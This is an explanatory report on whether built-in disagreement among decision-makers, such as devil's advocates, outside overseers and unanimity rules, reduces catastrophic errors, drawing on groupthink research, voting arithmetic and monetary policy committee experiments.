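# Does built-in disagreement among leaders improve decisions about catastrophic risk?

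## What built-in disagreement is and how to tell whether it helped

Built-in disagreement is a lasting rule or appointment that makes opposition among decision-makers likely. Examples include seats reserved for outside economists on a central bank's rate-setting committee, a permanent office in an intelligence agency for contesting the agency's own conclusions, and a rule that a missile force cannot launch until two officers agree. Disagreement that arises without such a rule or appointment, as when two executives fall out or an engineer speaks up, may be useful but is not built in. A proposal that is never adopted does not count either. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, then head of US central intelligence, proposed a formal way to challenge analysts' conclusions. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the proposal never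 led to a decision to create such an office or procedure.

Supporters of built-in disagreement argue that people who work together come to share assumptions, and that someone needs a reason to question those assumptions. Critics expect delay, deadlock (no option gets the required consent) or a split (a lasting break in the leadership). The dispute matters most, and is hardest to settle, where mistakes are rare and irreversible, as with nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and perhaps the most capable AI models.

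### Four forms

Built-in disagreement takes four main forms. An organization can appoint decision-makers with different views. It can assign opposition by telling a person (a devil's advocate) or a group (a challenge team) to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. It can install overseers who are independent of the executives and have some power over them, such as a company's outside directors. Or it can adopt a concurrence rule, which requires more than one named person or body to consent to an action.

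Suppose the director of a laboratory wants to resume work on a dangerous virus after a repair to the air filters, but a safety engineer thinks the repair is inadequate. If the engineer is one of five voting members of a committee, the other four can outvote her and resume the work. If the director has made her devil's advocate, she writes the strongest case she can against resuming, but the director may read it and resume anyway. If she sits on an outside board with power over the director, she can stop the work if the board hears of the plan in time and enough of her colleagues agree. She has a veto, the power to block an action alone, only if the laboratory's rules require her signature before the work can resume.

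She may be mistaken. If the filters leak, resuming the work is a wrong approval, meaning that an action goes ahead when somebody should have stopped it. If the filters are sound, withholding her signature is a wrong refusal, and the laboratory loses months of research for nothing. Adding a required signature can turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse, so a concurrence rule makes wrong approvals less likely and wrong refusals more likely. How much depends on the voting arithmetic, which comes next. A fair judgement of any arrangement has to count both errors, since a body that refused everything would never make a wrong approval. Wrong refusals are easy to miss, because an action that nobody took leaves little trace of what it would have achieved.

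Formal titles are a poor guide to which form of built-in disagreement an organisation has. Vandenbussche (2006), in *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund, described a ten-member monetary policy committee at the People's Bank of China that could only advise. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, concluded that the US Secretary of Defense only advises the president on using nuclear weapons and that the president need not listen, although many people believe the secretary must agree. As he understood it, China's system for using nuclear weapons requires the heads of two committees to agree, but one man headed both. A practical test is to ask what happens if a particular person says no and the others want to go ahead.

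It also matters what the members disagree about. Vandenbussche separates differences in preferences (how much unemployment is worth accepting to lower inflation) from differences in beliefs (how close the economy is to overheating). Members who want the same thing but know different things gain by pooling what they know, while members who want different things may have a reason to withhold information. Differences in belief help only to the extent that the members have different information. Five experts with the same training, working from the same data, can all be wrong for the same reason.

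### Two meanings of "red team"

Intelligence agencies often call a challenge team a red team, but AI companies use the same term for a different job. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies set up teams to question their own side's assumptions. Congress used the term in this sense in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign a person or entity to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis (commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis')" where appropriate.

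An AI red team, by contrast, usually probes a model for dangerous behaviour. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the typical members as testers who try one prompt after another to make the model produce output its developers have forbidden. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have kept the probing but dropped the older practice of asking whether a project rests on sound assumptions, or should exist at all.

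The distinction matters a lot when designing a leadership body. A tester who extracts instructions for a weapon from a model has shown that the model will provide them, but somebody still has to argue about whether that should stop the release. A company could employ hundreds of testers and still have nobody whose job is to contest the executives' conclusion.

### The groupthink hypothesis

The best-known case for building in disagreement comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971. He meant a condition of close-knit groups in which members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". Aldag and Fuller (1993) set out his causal chain in *Beyond Fiasco*. It starts with cohesion, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. He added stress and faults of organisation (isolation, a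 leader who pushes a preferred answer, no methodical procedure, members who are too alike). These produce symptoms such as self-censorship and pressure on dissenters. The group then considers few alternatives, searches poorly for information, makes no contingency plans and decides badly. Several of Janis's remedies amount to built-in disagreement: outside experts who challenge the members, subgroups that meet separately, and a "second-chance" meeting after the first consensus.

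Janis drew the theory from a few historical cases. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists four American fiascos (the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor, the crossing into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion, and the escalation in Vietnam) and, for contrast, two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. The sample was small, and Janis knew the outcome of every case. Aldag and Fuller's main objection is that most of the support came from looking back at failures, with little comparison between the processes behind good and bad decisions. Experiments have found that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process from it.

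Later work on the same cases partly supports them. Clark McCauley checked which of Janis's preconditions were present in six groupthink decisions. Cohesion and outside threat were present in every case, good or bad. Across the six groupthink decisions, the other preconditions were present 21 times and absent 15 times. Without the Watergate cover-up, which Janis had added later, they were absent as often as present. McCauley also divided the missile crisis, one of the two model successes, into two stages. President Kennedy's advisers first settled quickly on a military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then carefully debated which one.

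Experiments also give the full theory little support. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in 2000 and found two that held. Seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Aldag also objects to the circular use of "groupthink" to mean whatever happened before a bad decision, a definition under which no failure could count against the theory.

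Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink and found little support for the claim that cohesion does harm. The review found fairly consistent support for the claim that groups tend to bring out fewer facts and consider fewer options when their leader presses a preferred answer. Aldag and Fuller caution that this is partly true by definition, since a group whose leader closes off alternatives will examine few of them. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to break up a friendly leadership team and a better reason to keep its most senior member from announcing a preference first.

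### Three standards of success

When people say that a dissenting member or a challenge team "worked", they may mean that the group considered more information, that it judged more accurately, or that things turned out better. Researchers measure these separately, and an arrangement can improve one without improving another.

Information is the easiest to observe. In three of the studies Esser reviewed, the experimenters gave each member some facts that nobody else had and then counted how many came up in discussion. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer. In one common exercise, a group ranks the items saved from a shipboard fire by their value for survival, and researchers score the ranking against one made by experts. When Callaway, Marriott and Esser used this exercise in 1985, groups with a set decision procedure took longer to decide and ranked the items no better.

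More information doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, because they also have to give it weight. Vandenbussche describes experiments by Ilan Yaniv in which participants estimated the dates of historical events and then saw other people's estimates. The advice made them more accurate, but less than it could have, because they trusted their own opinions too much and discounted advice more the further it was from those opinions. A built-in dissenter's view is meant to be far from the listeners' own, so they will discount it the most.

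People ultimately care about outcomes, and researchers can sometimes study them. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for seven defects in how US presidents and their advisers made decisions. Crises with more defects ended worse for American interests and increased international conflict more. Esser treats this as support for one part of Janis's theory, that a bad process leads to bad decisions. However, it is a correlation across 19 cases, and hard crises may cause both hurried meetings and bad outcomes. The comparison was still possible because some crises had gone well and others badly.

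### Sixty decisions without a disaster

There are usually no catastrophes to compare. Suppose a body has made 60 dangerous decisions and none ended in disaster. If each decision had the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of a clean record over *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest chance of disaster consistent with the record at 95% confidence. The answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, or about 5% per decision for this body. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

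For 60 decisions the limit is 3/60, or 5% per decision (the exact figure is 4.9%). A body with a true rate of 5% would cause, on average, three disasters in its next 60 decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 decisions without a disaster, or 250 years at one decision a month.

Showing that an arrangement *reduced* the risk is harder still. Suppose a second required signature halves the chance of disaster per decision, from 1% to 0.5%, which would be an excellent result. A body with the signature then has a 74% chance of making 60 decisions without a disaster, compared with 55% for a body without it. An observer who began with even odds on whether the signature helps this much should be about 57% confident that it does after seeing a body with the signature make 60 decisions without a disaster.

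In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson work through a similar medical case. A national audit found that 1 in 100 deaths from sepsis was avoidable. One hospital changed its procedures and then saw no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could still be as high as 6%, so the record does not establish an improvement. They prefer a best estimate of 2/(5*n*), here 0.8%, which does suggest one. Their formula is useful for comparing treatments, but when nothing has gone wrong, it depends only on the number of trials. Any body that made 60 decisions without a failure would get an estimate of about 0.7%, whether or not it had a dissenter. At the national rate, a hospital that had changed nothing would have had a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths among 50 patients.

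*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything else that is known about the risk, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. That is sound, but the other knowledge has to come from somewhere. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from one decision to the next. Wellerstein raises this objection to people who take comfort in the record of nuclear command so far, because the weapons, procedures and people have kept changing. A company that approves a more capable AI model every few months has the same problem.

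### Borrowing evidence from other fields

Evidence about built-in disagreement therefore has to come from decisions that resemble those about catastrophic risk in some respects but provide more to measure. Each differs from decisions about catastrophic risk in ways that affect what readers can infer from it.

| Setting | Reversibility | Repetition | Feedback | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
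| Catastrophic decision | None if it goes wrong | Rare | Often none before the harm | Minutes to months |
| Interest rates | High: the next meeting can change course | About eight meetings a year at large central banks | Inflation and employment data, after a year or two | Weeks |
| Intelligence judgements | Analysts can revise the estimate, but leaders may already have acted on it | Frequent | Patchy, and often secret | Hours to months |
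| Company boards | Usually possible, at a cost | Thousands of companies | Profits and share prices, with much noise | Weeks to months |
| Nuclear use | None | None in war since 1945; only drills and false alarms | Almost none | Possibly minutes |
| Laboratory groups | Complete | As many groups as the budget allows | Immediate where a right answer exists | Usually an hour or so |

Committees that set interest rates offer the best data but perhaps the most misleading comparison. A committee that cuts rates too far can reverse itself, so compromise is less risky, and being right on average matters most. Vandenbussche notes that models of juries, which choose between two fixed verdicts, fit these committees poorly because the members can bargain over many possible rates. A decision to launch a weapon or resume a dangerous experiment looks more like a jury's, since there may be no middle option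 for a dissenter to win.

Company boards can be studied in large samples, but companies choose their own directors, and companies that accept directors who challenge their colleagues may differ from the rest in other ways. In intelligence work, dissenters challenge a judgement, and a better estimate helps only if somebody acts on it.

Nuclear command comes closest in its stakes, but it is also where the difference in time available to decide matters most. Wellerstein gives speed as one of the main arguments for leaving the decision to a single leader, because missiles may already be in flight and waiting for a second person's consent could amount to a wrong refusal, with fatal results. That argument is much weaker for a laboratory or company that can spend three weeks on a decision and lose only that time.

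Laboratory experiments allow proper comparisons because the experimenter decides which groups get a dissenter. But Aldag and Fuller point out that the groupthink experiments used only students, not managers, politicians or military planners, and left out lasting power relationships. An executive who objects to the chief executive's plan may lose their job, a risk students don't face when they object to a ranking of survival gear. The experiments therefore provide much better evidence about how a group responds to an objection than about whether anyone will raise one.

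## Deciding how many people must agree before acting

How much one person's objection counts depends on how many people must agree before the group acts. The right number depends largely on how often people err and how much harm each kind of error does. A small worked example illustrates most of the theory.

Suppose the virus laboratory sends every request to resume dangerous work to three reviewers. In this example, which uses invented figures, each reviewer approves 20% of unsafe requests and refuses 20% of safe ones. They err independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

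If all three reviewers must approve, a dangerous request gets through only when all three err, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But a safe request gets all three approvals only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, so the laboratory wrongly refuses the other 48.8%. Majority rule fails when at least two reviewers err, which happens 10.4% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong approvals (share of dangerous requests) | Wrong refusals (share of safe requests) |
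|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three can approve | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Majority rule approves dangerous requests less often than a single reviewer does, and it also blocks safe work less often. Unanimity makes wrong approvals thirteen times rarer than majority rule does, but it also blocks almost half of all safe work. Whether unanimity is the better rule depends on how common dangerous requests are and how much harm each error does.

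Suppose 5% of requests are dangerous. For every 1,000 requests, majority rule then produces on average 5.2 wrong approvals and 98.8 wrong refusals, while unanimity produces 0.4 wrong approvals and 463.6 wrong refusals. Moving from majority to unanimity prevents 4.8 wrong approvals but adds 364.8 wrong refusals, or 76 for each wrong approval prevented. Unanimity is the better rule only if a wrong approval does more than 76 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

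Working in odds gives the same figure and shows more clearly where it comes from. Before anyone reviews a request, the odds that it is safe are 19 to 1. Reviewers approve safe requests four times as often as dangerous ones, so each approval multiplies the odds by four and each refusal divides them by four. Two approvals and one refusal, the only vote on which majority rule and unanimity give different results, leave the odds at 76 to 1.

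If one reviewer approves and two refuse, the odds that approval is right are 4.75 to 1, so the laboratory should let any one reviewer approve a request only if a wrong approval does less than 4.75 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If all three approve, the odds are 1,216 to 1. If a wrong approval does more than 1,216 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the laboratory should refuse even the requests that all three reviewers approve. A leak that started a pandemic could easily do more than 1,216 times as much harm as losing a few months of research. In that case, no voting rule for these three reviewers is strict enough, and the laboratory needs better evidence or more reviewers before it can approve anything.

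Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived the general condition for requiring unanimity. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer approves a good project divided by the chance that she approves a bad one, and let *r* be the same ratio for refusals. Let β be the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones if the organisation accepted everything. A committee of *n* members should require unanimity when β is at least *r* × *q*^(*n* − 1). In the laboratory *q* is 4 and *r* is 1/4, so β must reach 4 for a committee of three. With 19 safe requests for every dangerous one, the loss from accepting a dangerous request must again be at least 76 times the gain from accepting a safe one.

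They also showed that more agreement is needed when a larger share of projects is dangerous. Unanimity would become worthwhile at a cost ratio of 16 if 20% of the laboratory's requests were dangerous, but only at 396 if 1% were. A body that can sort proposals by risk beforehand may therefore do better to require unanimity for the riskiest class and a majority for the rest.

### Adding reviewers

The best-known result about group size is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more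 likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. In the laboratory, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time with three reviewers, 5.8% with five and 3.3% with seven.

Adding reviewers also reduces the wrong refusals that a strict rule produces. Suppose a wrong approval does 200 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A request should then go ahead only if approvals outnumber refusals by at least three, which means three out of three, four out of five, or five out of seven. Requiring four of five gives 0.7% wrong approvals and 26.3% wrong refusals, both lower than when all three of three must approve. Requiring five of seven lowers them further, to 0.5% and 14.8%. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that when reviewers are equally prone to both errors, the required number of approvals should rise by about one for every two members added.

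This is a good reason for a body that fears catastrophe to prefer a larger panel that tolerates one refusal over a small panel that tolerates none. The larger panel works only if the new members are roughly as good as the old ones. A reviewer who errs 20% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who each err 40% of the time, because the majority is wrong 25.6% of the time. An organisation that adds outsiders to a technical panel for variety, without checking whether they can judge the question, may make the panel worse.

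### Correlated errors

Reviewers' independence is harder to secure than their competence, and requiring unanimity helps much less without it. Suppose that all three reviewers share one judgement half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty pressure gauge, and judge independently the rest of the time. Each still errs 20% of the time, but when they share a judgement, three approvals protect the laboratory no better than one. Wrong approvals under unanimity rise from 0.8% to 10.4%, which is half of 20% plus half of 0.8%. Adding reviewers who rely on the same gauge barely helps, since even a panel of a thousand would approve 10% of dangerous requests.

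The ratio of 76 stays the same, because the reviewers can split two to one only when they are judging independently. But the odds that a unanimously approved request is safe fall from 1,216 to 1 to about 120 to 1. If a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the laboratory could act on unanimous approval from three independent reviewers but should not act on it from these three.

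Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, shared evidence, shared methods and even a hot or noisy room can still push everyone towards the same mistake. The entry rejects Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group is almost infallible, because misleading evidence can mislead most of a group of any size. Discussion makes votes less independent by adding to what the members have in common, although it usually leaves each of them better informed.

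Nine votes for a decision may reflect only two or three separate judgements. Central bank laws usually provide for majority voting, but Vandenbussche notes that members often reach a consensus first and vote only to ratify it.

This arithmetic is the best statistical argument for built-in disagreement, provided the members draw on different evidence. The laboratory could, for example, have one reviewer inspect the filters, another study the maintenance records and a third run a test with separate instruments.

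Pressure from above is more damaging than a shared mistake, because a shared judgement is usually right. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, studies a Talmudic rule that acquitted the defendant in a capital trial if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's explanation is that a ruler might control the court, in which case every judge would convict whatever the facts. A single vote to acquit would show that the judges were free of such control. In the laboratory, the equivalent is a director who sometimes makes all three reviewers approve. Dewan's formula implies that if the chance of this exceeds about 14%, three approvals are weaker evidence of safety than two approvals and a refusal.

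The argument is purely theoretical, and few organisations would reject a proposal because it had unanimous support. A director who knew about such a rule might also arrange a token dissenting vote, although Dewan argues that this would be harder for a captor than forcing unanimity. The same court took a more practical precaution by having its junior judges vote first, so that they would not defer to their seniors.

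### Letting any one person act

An organisation can end up with one of these rules without holding a vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of arranging people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, each level passes up only the projects it approves, so a project needs every level's approval. In a polyarchy, several units decide separately, and one approval is enough. A three-level hierarchy therefore makes the same errors as a three-person committee that requires unanimity, and a three-unit polyarchy makes the same errors as a committee in which any one member can approve a project. If a scientist can take a risky experiment to two other department heads after her own refuses, she works in a polyarchy, even if the organisation chart shows a hierarchy.

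The arrangements differ in how many reviews they need and how long they take. A committee of three always needs three reviews. In the laboratory, a hierarchy would need about 2.4 reviews per request on average, because it stops at the first refusal. A polyarchy would need about 1.3, because it stops at the first approval. However, a hierarchy takes longer to approve a request than a committee whose members review it at the same time. If each review takes a month, a three-level hierarchy needs three months and the committee needs one.

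For rare decisions, the time reviewers spend matters little compared with enormous stakes, so a committee is usually the better choice. Unlike a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy, a committee can also use intermediate rules, such as requiring four of five members to agree. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* likewise concludes that organisations that adopt either pure form usually end up with an inefficient structure.

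The polyarchy's weakness becomes more serious when the people who can act don't belong to one organisation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If the action is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of people. With *p* at 20%, the chance is 48.8% for three people and 89% for ten. This can happen even if nobody is biased. Extra people make the mistake more likely because the most optimistic person decides, unlike in Condorcet's theorem, where they help because the majority decides.

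One of their examples is the European rabbit. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

An organisation's internal voting rule only partly protects against this. Suppose five laboratories can each run the same dangerous experiment, and each asks three reviewers of its own. The chance that at least one laboratory approves the experiment is 42% if all five use majority rule and about 4% if all five require unanimity, assuming that all fifteen reviewers err independently.

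Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position share their information, defer to a majority vote, or demand more evidence than they would alone. They calculate how high to set this stricter threshold when the true value of an action and the error in each person's estimate both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two people, each should act only if she estimates the value at 0.54 or more, and the threshold rises to 1 if there are four. In their calculations for five people, a majority vote came close to the best possible result.

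They also point out that the curse works in reverse when anyone can block an action. If agreement must be unanimous, the most pessimistic member decides, and that member may be wrong. This is why the laboratory wrongly refuses 48.8% of safe requests. Their main example is the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, although they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest differences about the common good.

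*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, including that many advances came from people whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and that most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies may have suppressed initiative so strongly that some excess initiative was useful. The objection is strong where mistakes are survivable and silence does serious harm, as with many leaks and new ideas. It is much weaker for an action that could kill millions, because in the laboratory, letting any one person proceed makes sense only when the loss from a wrong approval is less than 4.75 times the loss from a wrong refusal.

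### Doubters who defer

The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote for what they privately believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that jurors who think strategically may vote against their private beliefs, and that requiring unanimity can then make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common.

If one of three reviewers sees signs of danger in a request, her own evidence might raise the chance that it is dangerous from 5% to 17%. But when approval must be unanimous, her refusal changes the outcome only if the other two approve. She may therefore estimate the danger as if both colleagues had seen none. Her doubt divides the original odds of 19 to 1 against danger by four, and their two approvals multiply them by sixteen, which gives 76 to 1, or a 1.3% chance of danger. She may then decide to approve. If all three reviewers have doubts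 but approve for this reason, the request passes.

With a 1.3% chance of danger, she should defer and approve only if a wrong approval would do less than 76 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The laboratory should have chosen majority rule below the same threshold, because both comparisons concern a request with two approvals and one doubt. If the potential harm justifies requiring unanimity, a doubter therefore has no reason to defer.

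Deference does harm when an organisation requires unanimity even though wrong approvals aren't bad enough, relative to wrong refusals, to justify it. Suppose a wrong approval is only 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If doubters always refused, each could do better by deferring to the others and approving. If they always approved, a doubter would learn nothing from the others' approvals and should refuse. The stable outcome is for each doubter to approve about 27% of the time. Wrong approvals then rise from 0.8% to 7.2%, yet the laboratory still refuses 37.7% of safe requests. Majority rule would do less than half as much harm overall.

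The reassuring part of this result depends on shared aims and independent evidence. If the laboratory puts the cost ratio at 200 but a reviewer whose bonus depends on the project acts as if it were 30, she will defer when the laboratory would want her to refuse. And if her two colleagues always share one judgement, their approvals count as one, and she should put the chance of danger at 5% rather than 1.3%. She should then defer only if the cost ratio is below 19, so counting the approvals as two would make her defer too easily.

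Real reviewers may not reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be unable or unwilling to make such calculations, that many simply want to vote honestly, and that discussion before the vote can make strategic voting less likely. However, Feddersen said in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that requiring unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought. An easy precaution is to have each reviewer write down her own estimate of the danger before she hears the others. A doubter then learns what her colleagues saw instead of having to guess it from the voting rule. This report discusses laboratory comparisons of majority and unanimous decisions with the evidence on monetary policy committees.

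### Choosing the default

Requiring everyone to agree favours the default, meaning whatever happens if the decision-makers do not agree in time. If a laboratory stays closed until all three reviewers approve reopening, dangerous work goes ahead 0.8% of the time. If the work is already under way and the same three reviewers must all agree to suspend it, any one of them can keep it going, and dangerous work continues 48.8% of the time. The effect of a unanimity rule therefore depends on which action needs everyone's agreement.

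How the laboratory counts missing answers also matters. Suppose each reviewer misses the deadline 10% of the time. If a missing answer counts as consent, wrong approvals under unanimity rise from 0.8% to 2.2%. If it counts as a refusal, wrong approvals fall slightly, to 0.6%, but wrong refusals rise from 48.8% to 62.7%. For a dangerous experiment that can wait, counting a missing answer as a refusal is better, and the laboratory can prevent some of the wrong refusals by naming deputies for absent reviewers.

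A default of refusal is easier to accept when the people affected can see how it will end. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a way for a group to escape the unilateralist's curse. This single case shows that scientists kept to a pause of several months, but it doesn't show that the pause prevented an accident.

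Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, observes that taking more time may make a decision more accurate but also less valuable. Sah adds that coordination almost always causes delay, which probably does more harm when conditions are changing quickly. A member whose consent is required may also withhold it to win concessions on other matters.

Refusing to act can be dangerous. Suppose an alarm suggests that the virus is escaping, and the proposed action is to seal the building and destroy the samples. If all three reviewers had to agree, they would fail to act in 48.8% of real leaks. If any one of them could give the order, they would fail in only 0.8%, but they would also destroy the samples in 48.8% of false alarms. Unanimity should be required for whichever step could cause irreversible harm, even if that step is doing nothing. Since a leak is much worse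 than the loss of the samples, one person should be able to order the shutdown, even if reopening needs everyone's consent.

Some decisions have no safe default. During an epidemic, the laboratory might be the only place able to test a vaccine against the virus. Thousands of people could then die if it stayed closed, and the cost ratio might fall from several thousand to ten, at which point majority rule is the best of the three-reviewer rules. Nuclear forces that require a second person's consent have the same problem and far less time to decide. The laboratory could agree in advance that a majority may reopen it during a declared emergency. Someone outside the laboratory, such as a public health authority, should then have the power to declare the emergency, because a director who could do so alone could set aside the unanimity rule whenever it was inconvenient.

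## Choosing members and taking votes on monetary policy committees

Committees that set interest rates offer a check on this arithmetic. Economists have studied the records of these committees and have also simulated them in the laboratory, by scoring students on how well they run an imaginary economy. The experiments show fairly clearly that a group does better than one person. The records of real committees are messier, but economists can learn more from them about what happens to members who disagree.

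### Students in charge of an economy

Alan Blinder left his post as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve believing that committees are slow to act. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested that belief on 20 groups of five Princeton students. In each game, players set an interest rate every quarter for 20 simulated quarters, trying to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. They started each quarter with 100 points and lost 10 for every percentage point by which they missed either target, plus another 10 if they changed the rate. At a random moment in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell, and the players had to spot the change among smaller random movements. They played alone, then as a group, then alone and as a group again. In group games, everyone received the same score.

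Groups averaged 88.3 points and individuals 85.3. Groups made their first rate change in the right direction 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. In a second experiment, which had no economic content, players drew balls from a computerised urn that began half red and half blue and then switched, without warning, to 70% of one colour. Groups guessed the colour correctly 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%.

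Blinder and Morgan were surprised that groups needed no more data than individuals before acting. In the interest-rate game, groups reacted an average of 2.30 quarters after the change, and individuals 2.45. However, Blinder and Morgan measured speed in quarters and draws, not minutes. They were quite certain that groups in the urn experiment took longer in real time, which would matter in an emergency.

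Two later experiments used similar games. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the interest-rate game with 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight. In *Committees versus individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2002) had 34 committees of five at the London School of Economics play a version based on the British economy.

| Experiment | Group size | Individuals' score | Groups' score | Data needed before acting |
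|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, coloured balls | 5 | 83.7 | 86.8 | About the same |
| Princeton, interest rates | 5 | 85.3 | 88.3 | About the same |
| Berkeley, interest rates | 4 or 8 | 81.1 | 86.6 | About the same |
| London, interest rates | 5 | 41 | 68 | Not reported |

The London scores are lower partly because players lost 40 points, rather than 10, for each percentage point by which they missed a target. A player who knew exactly how the London economy worked would have averaged about 85, so committees closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between individuals' average score and the best possible average.

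These gains are smaller than the jury theorem predicts. In both Princeton experiments, individuals got the direction wrong 15.7% of the time. If five such people voted independently, the majority would be wrong only 3.0% of the time. The actual groups were wrong 10.7% of the time in the urn experiment and 9.5% in the interest-rate experiment, less than half of the possible improvement. Group members had all watched the same misleading data and discussed it before deciding, so one would expect them to make many of the same mistakes.

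### Voting rules, leaders and discussion

Each Princeton group played half its games under majority rule and half under unanimity, which required all five members to agree. In the interest-rate game, they scored 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity. Neither that difference nor the small difference in speed was statistically significant. In the urn game, groups decided after slightly fewer draws under unanimity.

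The calculations in the previous section suggest that requiring unanimity should have caused delay. But Blinder and Morgan noticed that once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately, whichever rule applied, so unanimity didn't slow them down. The students had little reason to resist, since they shared a score and would play again in a few minutes. The result is reassuring about groups of people who want the same thing and don't feel strongly, but it is weak evidence about a committee on which one member believes the others are about to cause a disaster.

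At Berkeley, groups of eight outscored groups of four by 2.3 points, but the gap shrank to 1.3 points after Blinder and Morgan adjusted for how well the members had played alone. The larger groups gained mainly by changing the interest rate less often. Adding members beyond four therefore raised scores only slightly, at least when everyone did the same job with the same information.

Half of the Berkeley groups were led by the member who had scored highest playing alone. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. These groups did no better than the rest, even though their leaders had outscored the other members by an average of 10.8 points in solo play. Blinder and Morgan warn against reading too much into this, since a student who leads a group for an hour has little in common with a central bank governor. The experiment also involved no crisis and no dispute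 about the committee's aims.

In the London experiment, each student entered a preferred interest rate on a separate computer, and the computer set the middle one. In some rounds the members could talk, and in others they could only see one another's votes. Talking made no significant difference. Lombardelli and colleagues suspected that the votes already conveyed everything worth knowing, so they tried a variant in which members received private signals about the change in the economy at different times. Committees that talked scored 73.4, compared with 65.2 for those that did not. Only three committees played this variant, too few for a statistical test, but the direction of the result is plausible because discussion is most useful when members know different things.

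The London committees also scored slightly higher than their best member had alone (68 against 65). Part of the improvement came from the voting rule, because taking the middle vote discards the worst votes. The rest appeared to come from members learning from each other, since their scores fell when they played alone again.

All of these experiments compare groups with individuals. None compares a divided group with a united one or tests the effect of appointing a member for holding an opposing view. The Berkeley study's nearest test was whether groups with a wider spread of ability did better. They did not, but members can differ in ability without disagreeing. The experiments support giving a decision to a committee, but they don't show whether disagreement should be built into it.

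### Members who read the same data differently

Members of real monetary policy committees do disagree. The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates and normally has 12 voting members: seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, and four presidents of the other regional banks, who take turns. The remaining regional presidents join the discussion but don't vote.

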